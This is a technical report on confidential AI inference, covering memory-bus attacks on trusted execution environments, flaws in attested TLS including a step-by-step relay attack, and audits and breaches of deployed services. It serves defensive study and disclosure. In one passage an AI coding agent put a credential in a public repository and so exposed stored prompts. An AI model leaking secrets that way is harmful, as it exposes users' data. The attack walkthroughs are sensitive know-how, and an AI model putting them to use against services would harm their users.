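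The industry's documents also disagree about scope. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists bus monitoring, the method TEE.fail uses, among the basic physical attacks that a TEE should address. In NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may have physical access to the host and may tap the link to the GPU. But NVIDIA's protection depends on a CPU whose maker treats the same attacker at the memory slots as out of scope. A buyer who reads only NVIDIA's threat model would overestimate the security of the whole system.

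The critics have the stronger argument where a seller promises protection from the cloud company itself. Confidential inference can still stop a remote intruder or a neighbouring customer who breaks into the host. But for protection against an operator willing to physically open its own servers, the hospital depends on that operator's internal controls. ANSSI reached a similar conclusion.

The problem is worse when anyone can supply the servers. Some blockchain services accept any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues point out that these services rely on hardware so that nobody has to trust the operator, but the chip makers expect the operator to provide physical security. An inference marketplace that rents GPUs from strangers would have the same weakness.

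### Tying attestation to a known machine

If physical security matters, the hospital needs to know whose building the server is in. Standard attestation does not say. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, compares several ways to add this information:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD, using a signing key that AMD certifies | Only for AMD processors and, in practice, cloud companies |
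| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM (a separate security chip or a virtual version of one) | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations that keep a joint public register | Registration can require physical witnesses, and members vote on additions |
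| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | The verifier has to trust that organisation's physical security |

TEE Anchor uses the unique identifier that each major CPU platform already includes in its attestation report or certificates. An organisation signs the identifiers of its own machines. The verifier checks each report as usual, then looks for a matching signed identifier. In tests, this added about five milliseconds on Intel systems. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm, though the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

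Requiring a trusted organisation to sign each chip's identifier would stop an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home and uses it to imitate a server in a data centre. The manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the attacker's chip, and no trusted organisation would have signed that chip's identifier. An organisation that discovers a compromised machine could also withdraw its signature without waiting for the chip maker.

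The scheme does not protect the hospital from the organisation that signs the certificate. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who gain physical access to the organisation's machines, including through mismanagement or a compromised supply chain. If the hospital distrusts the cloud company, a certificate from that company adds little.

A signed machine identifier is more useful when one firm runs the service and another runs the data centre. Suppose a start-up offers confidential inference on servers in a large cloud company's data centre. A hospital using the service may distrust the start-up but trust the cloud company's physical security. The identifier would then show that the start-up had not moved the work to a server in its own office.

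The identifiers in Sakurai's scheme belong to CPUs, so the hospital still needs the measured software to check the GPU.

### Changing the memory encryption

Only new hardware can protect the hospital from an operator with an interposer. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, cannot alter the encryption engine. They expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

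Some newer Intel processors can attach a cryptographic tag to data in memory and check the tag when they read the data back. Intel recommends this integrity mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. The mode offers no comparable defence against WireTap or TEE.fail, because these attacks only read memory traffic and the tag check can only detect changes. Tags alone also cannot stop an attacker from replaying old data together with its old tag.

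*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to protect the link between the processor and memory. Each memory module would have its own secret key and certificate. Whenever the server starts, the module and the processor would agree on a shared key, which they would use to authenticate their traffic. This requires new memory modules and new processors, and the hospital would have to trust the module's manufacturer or whoever else certified its key.

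Fresh encryption addresses passive reading more directly. It is hard to scale because the processor has to track a changing counter for every block of memory and stop attackers from resetting it. Chuang and colleagues say that combining this protection with terabytes of memory needs more research. A memory system for confidential inference would need both fresh ciphertext to hide repeated values and replay protection to stop an attacker from restoring old ones.

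Even that would leave the addresses visible. The 2019 memory-bus study concluded that a complete defence would also have to remove timing information and keep the flow of traffic constant. A server that moves gigabytes of weights and cached data would have to send a great deal of dummy traffic to do this, so designers will probably leave some of the access pattern exposed and rely on software whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

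## What formal analysis found in attested connections

A hospital can verify a genuine trusted execution environment and still send a patient record to a different machine, because the attestation report may describe one server while the encrypted connection ends at another. This weakness lies in how software combines attestation with the connection, so it can exist even when the hardware works correctly.

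Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the result an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. The attacker redirects the hospital's traffic to a machine that the hospital's software accepts, reads the record there and forwards it to the genuine service. That service returns a correct summary, so the hospital notices nothing.

### Tying the proof to the connection

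TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. A TLS 1.3 connection usually begins with a handshake like this:

1. The client sends a random number and a public value, g^x, and keeps x secret.
2. The server replies with its own random number and g^y. Both sides can now compute the secret g^xy, which nobody watching the network can do.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key.
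4. The server sends a closing "Finished" message. Both sides then derive the keys that will encrypt application data, such as the hospital's record.

The certificate tells the hospital whose server it has reached. Attestation tells it what hardware and software a server is running. Attested TLS combines the two, and Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, sorts the designs by when the hardware signs the evidence:

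| Time of signing | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | TLS and applications stay unchanged, and many connections can reuse the evidence | The evidence may be old, and a TEE often has no trustworthy clock to date it |
| During the handshake | The application needs no extra messages | The handshake takes longer, and the keys for application data do not exist yet |
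| After the handshake | TLS stays unchanged, and the client can ask for new evidence later | The client has to hold back its data until the check finishes |

*Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) places Intel's RA-TLS in the first row and SCONE, a platform for running programs in TEEs, in the last. The dispute described below is mostly about the middle row.

Supporters of attestation during the handshake argue that it saves a network round trip. Measurements by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, suggest that the saving is often small. In his test, setting up a connection and producing the evidence took 140 milliseconds on an AMD server. On an Intel server it took 1,020 milliseconds, and checking the evidence took another 340 milliseconds. A basic connection to a neighbouring machine took less than two milliseconds.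 Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-chairs the IETF group working on the problem, replied that a round trip matters more between continents.

### What ProVerif can prove

Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and several co-authors tested these designs with ProVerif, a program that checks a protocol's logic. The analyst describes the messages each party sends, the checks it makes and the property that should hold. ProVerif assumes an attacker who can read, drop, alter and resend anything on the network but cannot break the cryptography. It looks for a way to violate the property across any number of simultaneous connections. If none exists, the analyst has a proof, but only for the protocol as modelled. If ProVerif reports a violation, it can usually show the sequence of messages behind the violation.

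For attested TLS, the property concerns a piece of evidence, *ev*, and the secrets of the connections on which it appears:

client accepts (ev, x) and server produced (ev, y) ⇒ x = y

Here x and y stand for connection secrets, not the exponents in the handshake. The property fails if the hospital accepts evidence on one connection that the server produced on another.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, define three levels of this property, depending on which secret has to match:

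| Level | Secret that has to match | What the secret depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret g^xy | The public values from both sides |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | The complete opening messages from both sides |
| 3 | The client's application key | Everything up to the server's "Finished" message |

Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. The hospital's record is encrypted with the application key, so only level 3 directly covers it.

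The proofs apply only to handshakes in which the server alone authenticates itself, and they do not cover connections that start from a key the two sides already share. The model cannot find coding mistakes in a product. It also assumes the attacker can obtain the private key the server uses to sign the handshake, and much of the argument over the results is about that assumption.

### Diversion to another server

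*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined Intel's RA-TLS and an early IETF draft for attestation during the handshake. Both designs send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. A client such as a hospital can therefore verify that it has reached approved software in a genuine TEE, but not whose server it is.

An attacker can therefore divert the connection to a different server that also passes attestation. Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion within a data centre from diversion to another one. Diversion to another data centre is more worrying for the hospital, because its record could end up on a machine in the attacker's building, exposed to the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their threat models.

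Keeping the ordinary certificate and adding attestation to it restores the check on the server's identity, as long as the certificate's private key stays secret.

### A relay with three parties

In a relay, the attacker obtains evidence from the genuine server and presents it as its own. To prevent this, designers put a value in the evidence that is meant to tie it to one connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list seven such choices for attestation during the handshake:

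| Value in the evidence | Who used it |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from TLS | Meta's Private Processing, in its original design |
| A separate nonce for attestation | No product named |
| An "early exporter", derived from the client's first message | No product named |
| The server's public key | No product named |
| Nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast; Cocos AI; a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium; Meta's updated specification |
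| Nonce, public key and early exporter | A version of the early IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relays. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to an IETF mailing list, reports that none of the mechanisms analysed reached even level 1.

Take the combination of a nonce and the server's public key, which four of the named systems use. Suppose an attacker has already stolen the temporary private key with which the genuine server signs its handshakes. The relay then runs as follows:

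1. The hospital opens a connection and sends a nonce. The attacker, who controls part of the network, answers in the server's place.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine server and passes on the hospital's nonce.
3. The genuine server returns evidence that contains the nonce and its temporary public key.
4. The attacker forwards this evidence to the hospital, uses its own public value in the key exchange, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
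5. The hospital's software finds genuine hardware, approved measurements, the right nonce and a valid signature, so it accepts the connection.
6. The hospital sends the record under keys that the attacker also holds. The attacker reads it, submits it to the genuine server and returns the summary.

The checks in step 5 all pass because the evidence covers the key that signs the handshake but not the public values from which the two sides derived their encryption keys.

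When the evidence contains the client's random number but no server key, the attacker can pass the attestation check without the stolen key. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine server, which returns evidence the client will accept.

### How demanding the conditions are

For the designs that include the server's public key, the attack depends on a leak of the matching private key. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet say this could happen through a flaw in the server's code, or if someone outside the TEE supplies the key and keeps a copy. A poor source of random numbers could also make the key predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, although Sardar and colleagues do not claim that this broke any attested TLS product. An attacker might also extract the key with an interposer on the memory bus, as TEE.fail did with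 signing keys from a confidential virtual machine.

An attacker who can read keys from the virtual machine's memory may also be able to read the record there, without a relay. But with a relay, the attacker could use a key from one brief leak to intercept later connections from elsewhere on the network until the service replaces the key. A service that creates a new key for every connection would leave the attacker very little time to do this.

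Gu, Chen and colleagues describe more generally what the attacker needs, which is whatever proves the service's identity plus the secret tied to the attestation. One stolen private key is enough if the service uses it for both purposes; otherwise the attacker has to steal both keys. They also describe an attack that doesn't require copying any secret from the genuine server, in which the attacker uses a TEE of its own that the hospital's rules accept. This works only if the attacker can read the data that reaches that TEE, so the hospital's rules have to specify the software as well as the hardware.

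Ordinary TLS also fails when the server's signing key leaks. Sardar objects that attestation should have added a second barrier, but in these designs the same leak defeats it too. That is a fair criticism of products that advertise protection beyond TLS, but it does not mean that anyone on the internet can read a confidential service's traffic.

### One CVE and many advisories

Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the relay attacks on 27 February 2026 and published a security advisory on 23 March. The vulnerability entry for its software, CVE-2026-33697, followed on 26 March, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, rated high. The entry's title includes the condition that the relay happens "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys". Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists the same four affected implementations as the researchers.

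On 19 July, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet announced at an IETF meeting in Vienna that several more vulnerabilities were being disclosed privately. The Consortium archived its proof of concept on 22 July, and the early IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast on 29 July, with a severity of 7.4. Privasys, another developer of enclave software, published seven advisories in early September and changed two of its libraries to perform attestation after the handshake.

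By September the researchers had counted 14 published entries, some with severity scores above 9, but there were fewer separate flaws than entries. Three entries, including one in the European Union's database, record the original Cocos AI vulnerability, and five describe the same fault in different Privasys components. The entry with the highest score concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, not a relay.

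Two more Cocos AI advisories are rated 9.1 for severity. According to its title, one covers software that could accept AMD evidence with an empty or missing binding value. A better protocol would not fix that, because the verifier has to check the value whatever it contains.

Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that ranking because they don't cover every hardware attack. WireTap and TEE.fail, for example, have no CVE because the chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope.

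The core result has better support because conferences accepted both papers after peer review and affected vendors confirmed the problem in their own products. In September, the researchers still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

### Releasing secrets only after attestation

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from the confidential computing company Anjuna, Van Lare (2026) accepts the finding but says it leaves the hardware root of trust intact, because the evidence in a relay is genuine. This is correct, and the researchers assumed sound hardware from the start.

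Anjuna's alternative is to attest each enclave before any application connection exists. Only an enclave that passes receives a shared secret, which the two ends use to set up their connection. A machine that merely forwards another machine's evidence never gets the secret, so it cannot complete the connection.

Anjuna's approach resembles the way a model owner releases the key to its weights. In both cases, the evidence has to include the enclave's public key, or an attacker could relay the evidence and collect the secret key. The approach avoids the flawed handshake designs, but the secret key still has to stay inside the enclave, since a stolen copy would let an attacker impersonate the service. Anjuna sells software that works this way.

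### The revised handshake draft

Supporters of attestation during the handshake changed the value that goes into the evidence. In the August 2026 version of their draft, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, compute it in two steps, where H is a hash function and KDF derives a new value from its inputs:

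base = KDF(H(client's and server's opening messages))

binder = KDF(base, H(server's public key))

The opening messages contain fresh random numbers and public values from both sides, so every connection has a different binder. In the relay described above, the attacker used its own public value with the hospital, so the binder the hospital computes would not match the one in the genuine server's evidence. The attacker could make the binders match by forwarding the genuine server's opening message unchanged, but then it would not know the secret needed to read the record.

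Sardar and colleagues argue that the new binder still allows relays, because it contains no secret shared by the two ends. Sheffer and colleagues reply that the binder must be unique but need not be secret. Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) agree with Sheffer and colleagues in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*, and three of them also worked on the revised draft.

The revised design appears to stop the relay described above, provided the TLS software runs inside the TEE. Sheffer and colleagues say TLS typically runs outside it. A hostile host can then conduct the handshake itself and ask the TEE to sign the binder it needs. Their draft requires the TEE to check the binder against its own key, but they acknowledge that this does not secure TLS software outside the TEE. Whatever binder is used, the host could read the hospital's record once that software decrypted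 it.

The new binder is not among the seven mechanisms that Sardar and colleagues modelled. Sheffer and colleagues say their design still needs formal validation. Until someone publishes that analysis, the hospital has a plausible argument for the revised design but no proof.

### The SEAT working group

The early draft went first to the IETF's TLS working group as a candidate for adoption. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group's process for formal analysis led to a study that found the draft broke server authentication. The work then moved to a new group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT).

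SEAT will first document use cases and then write a standard for attestation over TLS 1.3, according to its charter on the IETF site. It may add extensions, but it may not change existing TLS messages or how TLS derives keys. The charter also requires formal analysis to proceed alongside the specification. Sardar (2026) says that SEAT is the first IETF group whose charter requires this.

Sardar and co-authors had proposed a possible repair for attestation during the handshake, a binder that reaches level 2. The ban on changes to TLS excludes it because it modifies the message in which the server signs the handshake. They doubt that attestation during the handshake can reach level 3, because the server sends its evidence before the application keys exist.

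Sardar therefore now favours attestation after the handshake. An earlier conference abstract by Sardar had recommended attestation during the handshake for its security and speed. Sardar has a stake in the outcome as a co-author of a competing draft, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*. But the two camps overlap, since Sheffer presented that draft to the group in November 2025 and later led the revision of the handshake draft.

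The minutes of that meeting, the IETF's *SEAT* (2025), record little agreement. Ten people said they had read the draft and 16 said they had not, so the chairs left the mailing list to decide whether to adopt it. Paul Wouters, an IETF area director, told the group that "Nothing is excluded at this point" and asked how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation succeeds.

Wouters's question is about the main practical risk of attesting after the handshake. If the hospital's software sends the record before the check finishes and the check then fails, the record cannot be recalled. Gu, Chen and colleagues address this with TLSLatch, a program on the client that blocks outgoing data until it has verified the server's attestation for that connection. The application and its TLS library need no changes. The researchers tested TLSLatch with a confidential virtual machine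 on processors from Hygon, a Chinese manufacturer. Small requests finished 57% to 66% sooner than with TNG, an existing gateway, running in a mode that encrypts the data twice.

Other proposals divide the problem differently. The IETF's *FACTS-TLS* (2026) uses separate keys for identity and attestation. Ritz, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies*, try to keep evidence tied to the true endpoints when a provider's front end decrypts the first connection. By the summer of 2026 the main documents stood as follows:

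| Document | When the server attests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* | After the handshake | Individual draft |
| Revised draft by Sheffer and colleagues | During the handshake, with several options for repeating it later | Individual draft |
| *FACTS-TLS* | During the handshake | Individual draft |
| Architecture by Ritz and colleagues | During, after or both | Individual draft |
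| Security goals and use cases | Leaves the choice open | Adopted by the group |

Anyone can submit an individual draft, so such drafts do not carry the group's endorsement. The adopted draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), lists binding to the connection as a goal and cites CVE-2026-33697 as the reason. It also says evidence should be tied to a machine identifier to prevent diversion. It sets goals for a protocol but does not specify one, and in September 2026 the competing protocols were still individual drafts.

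### Products that shipped before the standard

Without a standard, each developer invented its own way to carry the evidence and bind it to the connection. Cocos AI and Contrast sent their nonces in TLS fields meant for other purposes, such as the name of the requested server. Meta reused the client's random number from TLS. Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and did not find the relay attack.

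A common specification alone would not have prevented the flaw, because the Consortium's proof of concept implemented the early IETF draft and had the same flaw. If the TLS group had standardised that draft when its authors first asked, the flaw could have spread to many more products. The formal analysis was useful because it came before adoption. TLS 1.3 benefited in a similar way from formal models that researchers published in 2017, while it was still a draft.

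Repairs to products already in use have been slow and uneven. The researchers first contacted a vendor in October 2025, and Edgeless Systems published its advisory almost ten months later. Privasys has since changed its design, but it again had to choose its own method, as the first developers did, because SEAT had not yet adopted a protocol. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet listed no attacks on the Exported Authenticators draft in July 2026, but that is not evidence that products that attest after the handshake in other ways are secure.

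## What deployed services and their audits show

Apple, Google, Meta and several smaller companies now run confidential inference for real users. The public record on these services includes outside audits, published software and November 2026 reports of break-ins at two providers that sell confidential inference.

### The retention disputes of 2026

Most AI providers rely on a promise to protect prompts. Under "zero data retention" (ZDR), a provider agrees not to store prompts or answers after processing a request, but its servers still handle the text in readable form while the model runs.

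In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep customers' sessions with its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026). The rule covered business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Some that handle large amounts of sensitive data objected. By September, Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models.

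Faced with a different complaint, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It could have given a firmer answer if it had been technically unable to read or keep that research.

### Two million bait prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, tested whether providers kept their promises by putting "canary tokens" in two million prompts. The tokens were web links and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Each appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew which prompt had been read.

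The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes several ways in which prompts escaped between July and November:

- Attackers stole data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Some were requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived.
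- Sellers on an inference marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected the prompts. Another company's routing service was quietly forwarding some of its customers' traffic to that marketplace.
- A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. This included about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no retention or no data collection.

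Opening a link proves that someone or something read the prompt, but not that the lab kept a copy. Dragos has better evidence of retention from another prompt, whose link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December it still had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

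OpenRouter also links to notices from affected providers. A leak at one of these providers, Together AI, exposed stored samples of prompts from June and July. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* (2026) traces the leak to an AI coding agent that put a credential in a public repository.

Confidential inference could have prevented much of this. An attacker who copies traffic where it enters the provider's network gets only ciphertext if the hospital encrypts its record to a key held inside the enclave. A marketplace seller with an ordinary server could not pass attestation. But the hospital's software has to check the attestation and refuse to send the record if the check fails. It also needs evidence that the attested program doesn't store prompts.

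### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the model on a user's device. At first, it ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In 2026, Apple began to extend it to Google Cloud, on servers with Intel TDX processors, Google's Titan security chips and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, while continuing to run its own servers. According to InfoQ (2026), the device encrypts each prompt to the TEE, which encrypts the answer before returning it.

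Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several protections beyond ordinary confidential computing. Apple counts the host's operating system and firmware as part of the trusted computing base, and applies its rules on public inspection and administrator access to them too, rather than relying on the TEE alone to stop a hostile host. Google Cloud describes an open-source version of the host software that the two companies built for this purpose.

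Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Its attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from different vendors for parts that could leak user data if compromised. Both measures should make an attack like TEE.fail harder, because a key stolen from one Intel processor would not be enough to impersonate a server in Apple's fleet. A separate confidential virtual machine inside the server holds the attested keys, away from the software that reads incoming data.

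Apple promised to publish all the software binaries for the Google Cloud version and to give researchers access to live servers through its bug bounty programme. The protections were to be added gradually over the summer of 2026, so prompts sent early in the preview may not have had all of them.

Outsiders have found at least one flaw in PCC. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* reports that Apple paid $150,000 for a bug found in its virtual research environment, a copy of the server software that researchers can run. It also cites a paper that criticises Apple's builds for not being reproducible, which means researchers can't tie the published binaries to particular source code.

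In a report published by Apple (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls for security, processing integrity and confidentiality in the system that provisions PCC servers. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026, before the expansion to Google Cloud. Such a review can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but it does not replace a search for flaws in the inference software.

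### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs Gemini models on its own accelerators, called TPUs, for tasks that would otherwise run on a user's phone. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes this service as a space that keeps the data private to the user.

Google protects CPUs and TPUs differently. A technical brief from the company describes an AMD-based TEE for work on CPUs. For the TPUs, which run the model, it describes a "hardened TPU platform" with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". TPUs lacked native confidential computing as of October 2025, so users depend more on Google's own design and operations than they would with an accelerator that produces its own attestation. The design removes remote command-line access to the TPU platform, so administrators can't inspect it by logging in remotely.

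The security company NCC Group reviewed the system between April and September 2025. The company's *Public Report* (2025) divides the work into a review of the architecture and a closer study of selected components. The components included the library that sets up encrypted sessions and the relay that hides users' internet addresses, according to InfoQ (2025).

The relay in Google's Private AI Compute had a timing side channel that could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. *Google launches Private AI Compute* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal. That reasoning is plausible when the service is busy, but less so at quiet times or against an attacker who can watch one person for months.

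The full report from NCC Group (2025) also lists gaps in coverage, which affected parts of the relay, the front-end server, crash dumps, the rules on outgoing data, and the attestation and encryption between the front end and the model. The auditors still considered their coverage reasonable. But a prompt might escape from an otherwise secure server through crash dumps or outgoing connections, so these gaps weaken the audit as evidence that prompts stay inside.

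### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. To summarise messages or suggest replies with a large model, Meta needed servers that could process the text without exposing it to the company. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) also requires that any attempt to weaken the protection either stop the system or be discoverable by the public.

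*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, by zabuqasem, reports that messages become readable inside a TEE on servers that combine AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains that Fastly runs a relay that hides the user's identity from Meta, and that Cloudflare keeps transparency logs of the server software and of hashes of the instructions given to the model.

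Meta's service has the most revealing audits of the group. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on it and judged its privacy protections strong, but warned about its critical dependencies, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. It reported 21 findings. Trail of Bits, in a separate review before launch, reported 28, of which it rated eight as high severity (Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists them). The serious ones included these:

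- The server loaded some settings after the hardware had measured its software. An attacker could use one of those settings to make Linux load extra code into the program, and the measurement would stay the same.
- The measurements left out the tables with which the hypervisor describes the hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could list a fake device and use it to extract data from memory.
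- The verifier believed the firmware's own report of its patch level and did not check it against AMD's certificate. Old firmware with known flaws could therefore pass as up to date.
- The client did not send a fresh challenge. Someone who had once stolen a server's connection keys could keep reusing them with the old attestation.

None of these attacks required a flaw in the encryption or the chip, and in each case the hospital's verifier would have received a valid report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that developers should measure all critical data and never trust unmeasured input.

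Meta patched the flaws that broke the privacy model, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the final report, includes the auditors' review of the fixes. The review is good evidence about those flaws but weaker evidence that no others remain, because the auditors missed the attested TLS relay attack. Researchers still listed Meta's system as vulnerable to that attack in September 2026.

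### Cohere's Model Vault and Microsoft's Azure

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells Model Vault to companies that want their own deployment of its models. On 16 September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault at no extra charge. The service combines Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and prompts stay encrypted until they reach the confidential virtual machine.

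Manoj Govindassamy, who directs Cohere's serving software, told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report and that data stays protected in memory and between chips. The main memory of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs holds plaintext, so "protected" in memory does not mean encrypted. Kerner could not establish whether the service runs a new check for every request or only when the machine starts, so the report attached to an answer could contain old measurements.

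Cohere registers the reference values with Intel's verifier, so a match shows that the server runs software Cohere has approved. Customers can check this with open-source tools, but they can't yet read all the software. Cohere says it will publish the full serving stack so that independent auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. Until then, customers have to rely partly on Cohere's word that it can't see their prompts.

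Microsoft offers confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a Microsoft service that lets customers compare an attestation with a public list of approved versions. A promise of zero data retention doesn't give customers this check. A hospital using the service would still want a published audit of the version it uses.

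### What OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed

OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, among a set of privacy features for businesses. OpenAI promises to process prompts and answers in attested hardware that it can't read, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. On 25 November, chief executive Sam Altman announced that a small group of customers had begun testing the product. It was still in alpha and had no announced price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

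Most OpenAI customers therefore still rely on its policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company will not keep their prompts or answers or let staff review them. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in Zero Data Retention for its AI* (2026).

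Anthropic has published designs for confidential inference, including the one it wrote with Pattern Labs. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the product it announced in September 2026, instead changes who holds the records after the model has answered. Customers store the retained data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated monitoring sends its alerts to them. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's staff do not need to review the data. On that description, the product does not hide the prompt from Anthropic's servers while the model is running, so the hospital should not treat it as confidential inference. Anthropic planned to make it generally available later that autumn.

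### The services compared

The four services with the most detailed public descriptions differ most in what they let outsiders examine:

| Service | Accelerator | Where prompts become readable | What outsiders can inspect | Audits and fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC on Google Cloud | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Inside a TEE on Google's servers | Apple has promised all binaries, research tools and access to live servers | Ernst & Young examined provisioning controls before the expansion; Apple paid an outside finder for a bug |
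| Google's Private AI Compute | Google TPUs | Inside an AMD-based TEE and a hardened TPU platform | NCC Group's report and the code of the session library | NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay, which Google rated low risk |
| Meta's Private Processing | NVIDIA GPUs | Inside an AMD-based TEE and the GPU | Cloudflare's logs and two audit reports | 49 findings in all; Meta patched those that broke the privacy model |
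| Cohere's Model Vault | NVIDIA GPUs | Inside a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors | Attestation reports; Cohere has promised the source code | Cohere expects independent auditors to examine the code once it is public |

The number of audit findings is a poor way to rank these services. Meta's auditors found more than Google's, but they had a different scope and published more detail. A service with no published findings may not have been examined.

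### Break-ins at two confidential providers

Phala and NEAR AI sell inference inside TEEs, and both reported security incidents in November 2026. The incidents show two ways the protection can fail.

According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), the three providers that OpenRouter removed appear to have been AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. The attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection. Miller writes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported a similar problem with Phala's production traffic.

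Confidential providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic but accounted for one of the three removals. Three removals are far too few to conclude that confidential providers are less secure than ordinary ones. But the confidential provider's removal does show why a customer should check attestations itself. A hospital that reaches a provider through a gateway may be relying on the gateway to check them, and the gateway can also read the record unless the hospital encrypts it first.

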